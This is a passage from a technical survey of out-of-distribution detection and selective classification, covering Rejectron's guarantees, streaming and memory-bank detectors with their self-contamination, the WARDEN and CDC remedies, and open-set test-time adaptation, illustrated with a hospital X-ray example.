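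The result changes if the training set has only the healthy patients at 1, 2, 9 and 10. Then h labels everybody healthy, and any interval that avoids those four values is a rival. Suppose the pool has 15 patients at training values, one at 5 and four at 30. An interval around 30 disagrees with h on 20% of the pool, so Rejectron rejects the four patients there. An interval around 5 disagrees on only 5%, so the algorithm stops and labels the patient at 5 healthy, perhaps wrongly.

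### The two-sided guarantee

In the strictly transductive version, the training set and the pool each have n inputs. Both sets start as samples from the training distribution. The adversary then replaces any number of pool inputs, knowing the algorithm, the training data, f and h. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, and define

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

If Rejectron runs with ε = ε*, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

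- it accepts and mislabels at most a share ε* of the pool;
- it rejects at most a share ε* of the original pool inputs, including those that the adversary later replaced.

The second limit applies to false alarms, because the inputs the adversary left alone are the known ones. No such limit is possible on rejections of replaced inputs, since the algorithm should sometimes reject them all.

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is 7.6%. Reducing it to 1% would require n to be about 830,000. A user can also allow fewer errors by accepting more rejections, or the reverse, because the limit on rejected known inputs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. With n = 10,000, allowing only 2% errors raises that limit to 29%.

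The guarantee holds for any unknown share π, but it is less useful when π is small because it limits errors as a share of the whole pool. If π is 0.01, Rejectron could accept and mislabel every unknown input without exceeding the 7.6% limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the task with held-out evaluation *PQ learning*, where P is the training distribution and Q is the pool's distribution. The limits then apply to errors on fresh inputs from Q and to rejections of fresh inputs from P, and they are looser. For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, they are 26% for errors and 13% for rejections.

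### Why few errors and few false alarms remain

The limit on errors holds for every pool and follows from the stopping rule. Both f and h label the whole training set correctly, so f is a possible rival. If h mislabelled accepted inputs amounting to more than a share ε of the whole pool, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The limit on false alarms relies on the same symmetry as conformal p-values. Rivals agree with h on the training set, so Rejectron never rejects a training input. The original pool inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so each of the 2n inputs was equally likely to end up in either set. For any fixed rejection region, the probability that it contains k original pool inputs and no training inputs is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

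Rejectron's region depends on the data, so the proof must cover every region the algorithm could produce. After T rounds, h and the T rivals determine the region. They can split 2n inputs in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways, where d is the VC dimension, and multiplying this by 2⁻ᵏ gives the bound. A smaller ε allows more rounds and therefore more complicated regions, so reducing errors increases false alarms.

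### The cost of not knowing where the pool differs

Rejectron's error bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), which is slower than the usual d/n rate (ignoring logarithmic factors) when training and test inputs follow the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class.

The construction uses classifiers that assign the label 1 to exactly d whole numbers and 0 to all others. With d = 8 and n = 10,000, training inputs are spread evenly over the numbers up to 80,000. Pool inputs are spread evenly over the numbers up to 800, which include all eight numbers labelled 1. The training set contains about 94 of these 800 numbers and has no labels for the other 706.

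Rejecting all 706 would reject 0.9% of known inputs. Labelling them all 0 would mislabel about seven of the 800 numbers, or 0.9% of the pool. Labelling them all 1 would be far worse. A larger pool wouldn't help, because the learner already knows the pool's distribution and lacks only the labels. In the adversarial setting, a second lower bound shows that both the training set and the pool must grow in proportion to d/ε².

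### What "unknown" means here

Rejectron's guarantee assumes that every pool input, however different from the training data, has a correct label, given by f. An input is unknown in this sense if the training data don't determine which label is correct. Belonging to a new class is neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be unknown.

Goldwasser and colleagues motivate the method with a classifier that was trained before 2019 to detect abnormal lung scans and is then applied to scans of COVID-19 patients. The assumption can hold there, because "abnormal" is the correct label for a scan showing a new disease. It fails if the hospital's classifier must choose among ten familiar diagnoses, because none of them is correct for the new disease. A limit on labelling errors then does not determine whether the algorithm will reject X-rays showing that disease. The algorithm may accept them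 if all classifiers that fit the training set agree on them, just as it accepted the patients at 30.

Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for any class of finite VC dimension and any pool. Goldwasser and colleagues note that no similar guarantee is possible without a pool, even for intervals, which agrees with the non-learnability results of Fang and colleagues.

### When no classifier is perfect

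In practice, even the best classifier in the class makes some mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues call their model of this case semi-agnostic. It assumes that some classifier f in the class disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels in both the training and pool distributions, and that the user knows η.

Small amounts of noise can lead to many rejections or errors. Suppose η is 0.02, and that ten rare types of input each make up 1% of the training distribution. All ten have the training label 0, but the correct label for one of them is 1, and nobody knows which. The pool contains only these ten types, in equal numbers. Rejecting them all would reject 10% of known inputs, while labelling them all 0 would mislabel 10% of the pool. In general, no algorithm can guarantee that the rejection rate on known inputs and the error rate on the pool add up to less than √(η/8).

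Rejectron also has to change its search when labels are noisy. It normally gives a disagreement on one training input more weight than disagreements on the whole pool, so that no rival can disagree with h on the training set. With noisy labels, this could exclude f, because f and h may differ on a few training inputs. Rejectron therefore lowers the weight to about 1/√(8η), which is 2.5 when η is 0.02.

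With unlimited data, the error rate is then at most 2√(2η) + 2η, and the rejection rate at most 4√(2η). Both limits grow with √η, like the lower bound, but their constants are much larger. For η = 0.02, the limits are 44% and 80%. They fall to about 4% and 8% only if f is wrong on no more than 0.02% of inputs.

Independent errors in the training labels are easier to handle. If each label is wrong with a probability below one half, extra labelled data can correct the training labels, and the original guarantee then applies. But this requires at least dn² extra labelled inputs, up to a constant factor. Ignoring the constant, that is 200 million for intervals with n = 10,000.

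### Computation and large networks

Ordinary training software can search for rivals. The user builds a dataset containing n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label, and one copy of each accepted pool input with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival.

Finding that classifier can be very hard. Some pool labels in the artificial dataset are deliberately wrong, so the search means learning from noisy labels even if the original labels were all correct. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this is NP-hard even for classes as simple as disjunctions, which test whether at least one of several features is present.

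A large neural network can also fit every training label while giving the opposite of h's label to the whole pool, so Rejectron would reject everything in the first round. The bound is uninformative for such flexible classifiers, since with n = 10,000 it exceeds 1 once d is above about 350. ERD also treats disagreement between classifiers as the sign of an unknown input, but it creates the disagreement with arbitrary labels and limits it by early stopping. Rejectron has a guarantee because it searches for the classifier that disagrees most with h on the pool while still agreeing with it on the training data.

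*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron's idea for practical use. It trains an ensemble of classifiers to agree with the original classifier on the training distribution and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The method aims to test whether the original classifier still works, since some changes in the inputs don't harm its performance.

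### The letter experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test pools had 48,000 images, half of them new images of the same letters. The rest were capital letters in the first pool and, in the second, 3,000 copies of each of eight images that the classifier had mislabelled, with one pixel changed slightly in each copy.

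The simplified method is a single round of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training set and disagree on the pool. URejectron needs no labels and can work alongside any classifier, but its search is harder and it may reject more inputs than necessary. A single round amounts to training a classifier to tell the training set from the pool. At a suitable threshold, this classifier rejected few known letters, and the accepted pool images had a low error rate. The experiment supports using a pool, but it doesn't test Rejectron's repeated search.

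For comparison, SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without using a test pool, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals and 76.8% with the repeated mistakes. The 76.8% probably covers only the near-copies, because SelectiveNet accepted most of the ordinary letters and labelled nearly all of them correctly.

### Rejecting with less computation

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces the search for rivals with an easier task. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to tell pool inputs from training inputs, and rejects only the inputs that clearly come from the pool.

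The first step matters if the class of classifiers is simple. Suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the centre of a compass, the training inputs lie at north and south, and the pool adds inputs at east and west. Opposite points always fall on opposite sides of such a line, so no line separates east and west from north and south. But if h puts north and east in one group and south and west in the other, a line can separate the training input from the pool input in each group.

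Slice-and-Dice needs only a *reliable learner*, which handles noise while making almost no false positives. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Both appear harder than learning from clean labels and easier than learning from arbitrarily noisy ones. For example, an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (tests of whether several features are all present) would also give an efficient way to learn formulas that join several conjunctions with "or", which has been an open problem since 1984.

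### Putting a price on abstention

In the other 2021 paper, Kalai and Kanade give each abstention a fixed cost α, where a labelling error costs 1. Their method considers every classifier that fits the training set and chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst loss any of them could imply. The expected loss per pool input is at most

α · TV + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

TV is the total variation distance between the training and pool distributions. If known and unknown inputs don't overlap, TV equals π. With α = 0.1, π = 0.1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.016. Over the whole pool, that is equivalent to 159 errors, 100 of which come from abstaining on the 1,000 unknown inputs.

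The second term shrinks with d/n, as in ordinary learning. This doesn't contradict the √(d/n) lower bound, because the new method is penalized only for abstaining on the pool, not for rejecting future known inputs. In the example with 80,000 numbers, TV is 0.99, so the bound allows the method to abstain on almost the whole pool.

A refined bound covers known inputs that become more common in the pool. If no kind of input is more than twice as frequent in the pool as in training, the first term disappears and the second doubles. A winter pool with twice as much pneumonia as the training data therefore need not cause any abstentions.

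### Accepting or rejecting the whole pool

In TDS learning, the model studied in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner accepts or rejects the entire pool. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the pool's distribution. It must accept with high probability when the training and pool distributions are identical.

One of their algorithms compares averages of single features and of products of up to k features in the two sets. If any average differs too much, the algorithm rejects the pool. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The algorithm is efficient for several standard classes, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

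A single decision to accept or reject the whole pool wouldn't suit the hospital, because a few X-rays of a new disease could lead the learner to reject all 10,000. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first learners of this kind that must accept whenever the training and test distributions are close in total variation. Any PQ learner can be turned into one of these tolerant learners, according to the same paper.

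Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove a converse for learners that make no assumptions about the distributions. A learner that rejects a pool after seeing m inputs can distinguish the pool from the training set. From such a learner, they extract a rule that distinguishes single pool inputs from training inputs slightly better than chance, by an amount proportional to 1/m. Using such rules repeatedly divides the input space into regions. The new algorithm rejects regions that contain mostly pool inputs and can label inputs in the other regions with few errors.

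The single decision is therefore no easier to compute than separate ones. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient method for all distributions would solve the open problem from 1984. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that linear classifiers can be learned efficiently if the algorithm can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the pool.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a convenient training distribution for PQ learning. Like Slice-and-Dice, its algorithm treats inputs with different predicted labels separately. It looks for a polynomial that is much larger on average over the pool than over the training set, rejects inputs where the polynomial is large, and repeats. For formulas that join s conjunctions of d features, the running time falls from about d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring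 constants and smaller factors in the exponents.

Their method also tolerates noise better than Rejectron. If the best classifier for both distributions is wrong on 1% of each, then with ample data and a limit of 20% on rejected known inputs, the error rate on the pool is at most about 11%. Rejectron's upper bounds in the same case are 30% for errors and 57% for rejections.

Two further papers extend the theory. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses Rademacher complexity to characterise how much data the whole-pool model needs when labels are noisy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, so that a system copying an expert's actions can hand control back to the expert when its environment has changed.

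## Detectors that update themselves on a stream of test inputs

The methods described so far need a complete pool before they can fit a detector. A hospital that wants warnings during the week can't wait until Friday. It can instead use a detector that scores and learns from each batch of X-rays as it arrives. The pool then grows with every batch, and most of these detectors keep only a summary or a small selection of it.

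### A running regression on the scores

*Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RTL, which uses linear regression to correct the scores of an ordinary detector that scores one input at a time. Let z be an input's features from the network's second-to-last layer, and s its original score. RTL finds the weights β that bring z·β as close as possible to s across the pool, then uses z·β as the new score. Inputs with similar features get similar new scores, so isolated errors tend to average out. If a pool consisted of ten X-rays with identical features, and nine scored 0.8 while one scored 0.2, RTL would give all ten a score of 0.74.

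The solution is

β = (ZᵀZ)⁺ZᵀS

where Z holds the features of all inputs, S holds their scores and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. Both products are sums over inputs, so the streaming version stores only two running totals. For a network with 512 features, these contain about 263,000 numbers, however long the stream. The correction needs some time to take effect, though. Until more inputs than features have arrived, the regression can usually reproduce every score exactly, errors included.

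The table shows the percentage of unknown images the detector misses when it accepts 95% of known ones, averaged over six collections of unknown images. The streaming version received 32 images at a time.

| Original score | Known data | Original | RTL, whole pool | RTL, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | CIFAR-10 | 51.4 | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| Energy | CIFAR-10 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
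| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Top probability | CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Energy | CIFAR-100 | 73.5 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 51.9 | 54.7 |

Streaming performs almost as well as using the whole pool. On ImageNet-1K, RTL cut the miss rate from 77.0% to 46.9% when the top probability was the detection score, and a variant that first discards the inputs with the largest errors reached 46.0%. The exception to these gains is on CIFAR-10, where RTL worsens ODIN, a detector that alters each image slightly before taking the top probability.

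Fan and colleagues also prove that RTL can rank every known input correctly against every unknown one. They assume that some linear score separates the two kinds by a gap t, and that the original detector's errors are independent with scale ν. If the features vary in only r directions, it is enough that t/ν exceeds

2√(2r · ln(2r/δ))

for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. With r = 2 and δ = 0.05, the gap must be more than eight times the scale of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a detector with such a gap already misranks fewer than one pair in a hundred million. The theorem therefore covers detectors that hardly need correcting, and the case for RTL rests on the experiments.

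Unlike the next group of methods, RTL always fits its regression to the scores of the original, unchanged detector, so a poor β in one batch can't distort the scores it fits to in the next batch.

### Memories of past inputs

Memory-bank detectors store some test inputs and compare new inputs with them. AdaODD, from 2023, adds the most familiar-looking inputs in the stream to a memory of known inputs. OODD, from 2025, adds the most unusual ones to a memory of outliers and scores a new input as more unknown if it resembles the stored outliers. According to Balachandran, the reported gains of both methods are substantial when the stream has a favourable mix of inputs.

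Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, store learned descriptions instead of images. TINS builds on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in one shared space. An earlier detector, NegLabel, compares each image with the names of the known classes and with a fixed list of unrelated words. Its familiarity score is

K / (K + N)

where K sums the image's similarity to the known class names and N sums its similarity to the unrelated words, both on an exponential scale. A fixed list may contain nothing close to the unknown inputs that turn up, so TINS extends it during use:

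1. Select each test image whose familiarity is below 0.3.
2. Put an invented word into the phrase "a photo of" and adjust the word's vector until the phrase matches the image. A penalty keeps the phrase away from the average image of each known class.
3. Discard the phrase if it matches any known class's average image at least as well as that class's own name does.
4. Store the phrase in a memory of up to 2,000, keeping those furthest from the known classes.

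Phrases that no longer fit in the memory go into a second store of the same size. When the second store is full, TINS adds the better half of it to the memory and keeps a random 2,000 of the combined set, so the memory doesn't fill with one narrow kind of outlier.

A growing memory also affects the score. If K is 100 and each of 2,000 words adds 0.01 to N, familiarity is 100/120, or 0.83. Another 2,000 would lower it to 0.71, though the image hasn't changed. TINS avoids this by splitting the words and phrases into random groups, averaging within each group instead of summing, and then averaging the groups' scores.

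With ImageNet-1K as the known data and detectors set to accept 95% of known images, NegLabel missed 25.4% of unknown images, OODD 18.8% and TINS 6.7%, averaged over four collections of unknown images. InterNeg, the best earlier method that adapts during testing, missed 14.0%. CSP, which uses a better fixed word list than NegLabel, missed 17.5%, so adaptation alone did not put OODD ahead. Three people worked on both OODD and TINS.

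Near-OOD images remained hard to detect. On two collections chosen to resemble ImageNet, TINS missed 57.9% of the images and InterNeg missed 65.4%, with almost equal AUROC values of 0.827 and 0.822.

When Yang and colleagues removed all the safeguards and just kept adding phrases, the miss rate was 44.3%, far higher than with NegLabel's fixed list. Random grouping with averages lowered it to 9.9%, and the penalty for resembling known classes lowered it to 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how TINS uses its memory in the score, rather than from keeping known inputs out of the memory.

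The second store made no difference in that test, but it cut the average miss rate from 14.1% to 9.6% when the four unknown collections arrived one after another. TINS did worse when unknown images were rare. On one collection of scenes, its miss rate rose from 2.5% with equal numbers of known and unknown images to 12.2% with 50 known images for each unknown one. Learning the phrases also slows TINS down. On one graphics card, it processed 263 images a second with no adjustment steps and 105 with 40 steps per selected image.

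### How mistakes accumulate in a memory

A memory-bank detector uses its scores to choose which inputs to store, and the stored inputs affect later scores. Suppose the hospital's detector adds the six most unusual X-rays from every batch of 64 to its outlier memory. In a week with no new disease, all six from each batch show familiar conditions. Similar X-rays in later batches then score as more unknown because they resemble the memory, so they are more likely to be added too. Balachandran calls this *self-poisoning* and models it with one number, the *impurity* ρ. For an outlier memory, ρ is the fraction of entries that are really known inputs.

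If a batch brings k new entries, w of them wrong, and the memory then holds n entries, impurity changes by

ρ_new − ρ_old = (k/n) · (w/k − ρ_old)

A memory with 18 wrong entries out of 90 has an impurity of 0.20. After ten new entries, five of them wrong, it has 23 wrong out of 100, an impurity of 0.23. The formula gives the same increase, (10/100) · (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03.

The next step is to describe how the share of wrong entries among the new ones depends on the memory. Balachandran uses a straight line:

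expected w/k = a + bρ

Here a is the share that would be wrong even with a clean memory, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. Impurity stops changing on average when ρ = a + bρ, so its equilibrium is

ρ* = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a fifth of the memory ends up wrong, twice the share of mistakes that would be added if the memory were clean. The equilibrium rises to 0.5 with b = 0.8 and to 1 with b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, even a tiny a eventually fills the memory with mistakes. Balachandran proves that impurity converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 as long as the memory keeps growing.

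In practice, a memory has a maximum size. If a full memory drops old entries at random to make room for new ones, each batch closes a fraction (k/n)(1 − b) of the remaining distance to the equilibrium. With n = 1,000 entries, k = 6 new entries per batch and b = 0.9, closing half the distance takes about 1,150 batches. A memory that has filled with familiar X-rays could therefore stay that way well into an outbreak.

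### Tests on 96 settings

Balachandran measured a and b in 96 settings, each combining a pretrained network with a pair of known and unknown datasets of images, text or documents. Unknown inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived at random or in bursts. As in AdaODD and OODD, the detectors added a fixed fraction of every batch to memory. They worked on stored features. The table gives the measured a and b for the outlier memory and the equilibrium they imply.

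| Unknown share | a | b | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The memory is least pure when unknown inputs are rarest, as they usually are at the hospital. Bursts make this worse because most batches then contain no unknown inputs, yet the rule still adds its fixed fraction. Feedback becomes important only at higher shares of unknown inputs. At π = 0.01 it has almost no effect, since b is only 0.03 and 94% of new entries would be wrong even if the memory were clean.

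Balachandran's main description of the results emphasizes the feedback loop more. Pooled over all streams, the measurements fit a straight line almost perfectly, with slope b = 0.947, just below the critical value of 1. But a memory filled at a constant error rate ends up with that same error rate, so pooling streams with different error rates produces a slope near 1 even without feedback. Balachandran accepts that the slope reflects the rule of adding a fixed fraction. The pooled values also don't imply complete poisoning, as Balachandran states, since a = 0.048 gives an equilibrium of about 0.91, which agrees with the measured impurity of just over 0.9.

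The model also predicted the lowest share of unknown inputs at which at least half the memory would be wrong. In all 96 settings, the prediction was within a factor of about three of the observed share. This is a weak test because the observed share was about 0.01, the lowest of only four tested.

The damage to detection is clearer. In bursty streams with at most 10% unknown inputs, detectors with an outlier memory had an average AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detectors without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114, and 84% of runs were worse than without updates. At π = 0.01, bursts harmed the detector in every setting. Adding less to the memory reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On 12 of the settings, the average loss was 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it added half.

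The memory of known inputs was much safer, with an average loss of 0.026. When nearly all inputs in the stream are known, the ones that look most familiar are usually known too. But this memory also did little to improve detection, since even thousands of correctly chosen additions changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

TINS did not collapse in a similar test. When Yang and colleagues showed it all the known images before the unknown ones, it missed 3.6% of unknown images, fewer than with a random order. TINS adds an entry to its memory only if an image's familiarity falls below a fixed limit, so a batch of known images may add nothing. The order may also have made the result look better, because TINS scored the known images before it had added any phrases learned from unknown ones. TINS still uses its current memory to decide what to add, so the loop remains, and nobody has measured its a and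 b.

### Admission against a frozen reference set

Balachandran's first remedy, WARDEN, breaks the loop by leaving the memory out of the decision on what to add. It compares each input with a fixed *reserve* of known inputs, using the original detector's score, and computes a conformal p-value p. It then converts this into an e-value,

e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9)

and applies the rule for e-values at a target of 10%. In a batch of 64, the k highest inputs enter the memory only if each has an e-value of at least 640/k. Every admitted input therefore needs an e-value of at least 10, or a p-value of at most about 0.006. A known input rarely gets one that low, whatever the memory contains. With a reserve of 1,500 inputs, the expected number of wrong entries is at most 0.62 per batch, with 95% confidence in the reserve.

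This limit holds even if an attacker chooses the unknown inputs, because a wrong entry is by definition a known input, which the attacker doesn't control. The attacker can still keep unknown inputs from being detected. When Balachandran moved each unknown input three-quarters of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the reserve, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, but no known inputs entered the memory.

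In 4,800 runs at the standard settings, impurity never exceeded 0.111, partly because WARDEN adds so few inputs. The lowest possible p-value with this reserve is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of 72, so at least nine inputs must qualify at once before any can enter. If unknown inputs make up 1% of the stream and arrive at random, a batch will almost never contain nine of them.

A clean memory did not help. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC is the same as without updates. It flags an input if either the original score or the input's closeness to the memory is unusual enough, and each test gets half the false-alarm limit. The memory test raised the detection rate by a median of zero. On these features, a hospital would do better without an outlier memory, because giving the whole limit to the original score would have raised the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage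 points.

The guarantee also holds only if the reserve matches the known inputs in the stream. Balachandran took the reserve from held-out test data, but a hospital with a new scanner may have only X-rays from the old one to use as a reserve.

### A threshold corrected for contamination

That mismatch also spoils fixed thresholds, which is why the false-alarm rate in these tests was nearly twice its target. The second remedy, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), resets the threshold using recent scores from the stream. It doesn't try to identify the known inputs among them. By the mixture equation, for any threshold,

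share of stream flagged ≥ (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags at most a share α(1 − π) of the stream, its false-alarm rate is at most α, no matter how the unknown inputs score. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, it may flag the highest-scoring 9.5% of inputs. CDC subtracts a margin for sampling error from this share. With 4,000 recent inputs and an error setting of 0.05, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, so CDC would flag 7.3%.

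The drawback is that correctly flagged unknown inputs use up the same allowance. If all the unknown inputs scored highest, they would take up 5 of those 7.3 points, and the true false-alarm rate would be only 2.4%. When unknown inputs are common, the allowance is too small to flag them all. At π = 0.2, CDC could flag at most 8% of the stream and so catch at most 40% of the unknown inputs.

CDC also needs an upper limit on π. The hospital can set one as policy, and the guarantee then holds whenever the true share of unknown inputs is lower. Otherwise, CDC estimates π with Storey's method. Half of known inputs should have p-values above 0.5, so if only 45% of the stream does, the estimated unknown share is 10%. Drift that makes known X-rays look more unusual raises this estimate, which errs on the safe side, but unknown inputs that look ordinary lower it. The guarantee requires the increase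 to be at least as large as the decrease, and no one can check this without labels.

Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 runs with noticeable drift and at most 10% unknown inputs. The false-alarm rate was below the 10% target in every run and averaged 4.2%. CDC's median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set on labelled current data would have achieved.

### Why drift and contamination can look the same

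A method without labels cannot avoid some of that loss. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical streams of scores.

Suppose the hospital's threshold used to flag 10% of familiar X-rays, and 10,000 new X-rays arrive. In the first situation, 500 of them show a new disease, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of familiar X-rays above the threshold. The other 9,500 are unchanged, so 950 of them are also above the threshold, for a total of 1,450. In the second situation, there is no new disease, but a new scanner has changed the familiar X-rays so that 1,450 of the 10,000 are above the threshold, and the scores have the same distribution as in the first situation.

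The hospital sees the same scores in both situations and has the same old X-rays for comparison, so any method must behave the same way in both. If the scanner is the cause, every flagged X-ray is a false alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10%, the method can flag only 1,000 X-rays, or 69% of those above the threshold. But if the disease is the cause, the same rule catches only 345 (69%) of the 500 patients who have it. With labels, the hospital would know that the familiar X-rays hadn't changed, so it could keep the old threshold and catch all 500 patients, still with 10% false alarms.

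In general, a share α(1 − π) + π of the stream lies above the old threshold, and the method can flag only a share α. Its detection rate, or *power*, in the contaminated stream is therefore at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 0.1, this limit is 0.92 at π = 0.01, 0.69 at π = 0.05 and 0.53 at π = 0.1. A method may exceed it in a particular stream, but no method can guarantee more power while also meeting the false-alarm limit under every kind of drift. The earlier guarantees for a fixed pool aren't subject to this limit because they assume that the known inputs haven't changed.

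CDC's median of 67% doesn't make it nearly optimal, even though the limit at π = 0.05 is 69%, because the unknown inputs in the tests were easier to recognise than those in the proof, and some of CDC's loss comes from its margin for sampling error. When the results are split by the share of unknown inputs, its medians are 81%, 75% and 54%, and the last two are above the worst-case limits for those shares.

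### Adapting the classifier to a changing stream

The methods so far update only the detector, but a hospital with a new scanner may also want the classifier to adapt. *Test-time adaptation* does this without labels. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts a few of the network's parameters after each batch to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. In *open-set* test-time adaptation, the stream also contains unknown classes, so every batch includes inputs on which the network should not become more confident.

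Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. Half of each batch was corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which were the known data, and the other half was corrupted house numbers. The accuracy column gives the share of known images that the classifier labels correctly if it rejects nothing.

| Method | Accuracy on known images | AUROC |
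|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.745 |
| UniEnt with Tent | 84.6% | 0.872 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1% | 0.830 |

Tent made the classifier more accurate and the detector worse. SoTTA and OSTTA are designed to exclude unknown inputs from their updates, but their AUROC still fell. UniEnt raises entropy for inputs it classifies as unknown, and this improved detection a lot. The last row shows a simple change by Li and Shelhamer that gives each class its own probability instead of making them add up to 1, so all of them can be low for an unknown image.

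Rejecting unknown images also means rejecting some known ones. UniEnt rejected 89.5% of unknown images but accepted and correctly labelled only 65.2% of known ones, at the threshold where the average of these two rates was highest. The methods' own filters often did much worse. OSTTA's filter rejected 53% of unknown images, and only 52% of known ones were accepted and correctly labelled.

On corrupted ImageNet images with similar unknown classes, every adaptive method based on the standard ResNet-50 had an AUROC near or below 0.5. OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 35.0% as the unknown share rose from 25% to 75%. Long runs of unknown images did less harm here than Balachandran's bursts, but the two tests involve opposite problems. Here, many unknown inputs disturb a classifier that should learn from known ones. In Balachandran's test, unknown inputs are so scarce that the outlier memories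 fill with known ones.

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to errors in this sorting. Even with the best possible threshold, entropy sorted only 76% of images correctly on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 67% on corrupted ImageNet. Methods such as UniEnt therefore raise entropy for some known images and lower it for some unknown ones. Lowering entropy also makes known and unknown inputs harder to tell apart, because the final layer's weights stay fixed and the network becomes more confident mainly by lengthening the feature vectors of all inputs.

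ROSETTA adds two terms to the loss. One turns the feature vectors of presumed known images towards the average direction of their predicted class, which raises confidence without lengthening the vectors. The other shortens the feature vectors of presumed unknown images. Combined with Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10, ROSETTA had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.923 for UniEnt, and both had an accuracy of 84.3%.

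The term that shortens features improved detection but still lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Without it, accuracy was 85.7% and AUROC 0.856. ROSETTA also relies on an imperfect split of the images into presumed known and presumed unknown.

The same conflict appears with a fixed pool in *few-shot* classification, where each known class has only a few labelled examples, often one or five. Transductive methods use the unlabelled images to refine their model of each class. In *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023) found that methods which treat every unlabelled image as known generally classify known images better but detect outliers significantly worse. These methods fit the outliers to the known classes and become as confident about them as about known images.

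Their alternative, OSLO, gives every unlabelled image a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is to be known. It repeats three steps:

1. Raise the weight of images that lie close to the centre of their likely class, and lower it for the others.
2. Update each image's class probabilities, keeping them nearly equal if its weight is low.
3. Recompute each class centre as the weighted average of its images.

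Suppose a class has one labelled image at position 0 on a line, and the method assigns it two unlabelled images, at 1 and 10. Treating all three as known puts the class centre at 3.7. Weighting the unlabelled images by 0.9 and 0.05 puts the centre at 0.7, and the image at 10 still looks like an outlier.

OSLO's weights and centres depend on each other, so early mistakes could compound here too. The labelled images limit this because they always keep their correct class and a weight of 1. In tests on five datasets with about a dozen pretrained networks, OSLO detected outliers better than the ordinary and transductive methods, and it classified known images about as well as the best transductive ones.

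## Comparison with detectors trained on a separate auxiliary dataset

The methods so far learn about unknown inputs from those that the classifier receives in use. A hospital could instead train its detector before the first patient arrives, on other images already identified as outliers. Text and images are available in enormous quantities, and a detector trained on some outliers may learn to recognise others it has never seen. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed this approach in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and found that it significantly improved detection on both language and image tasks.

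In most experiments that compare the two approaches, the detector fitted on the unlabelled pool performs better. But in most of these experiments, the pool contains the same kind of outlier that later appears in the test, while the auxiliary dataset contains a different kind.

### Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning

Outlier exposure uses the same loss as DCM, with the auxiliary dataset in place of the pool. The penalty, weighted by λ, trains the classifier to have low confidence on the outliers.

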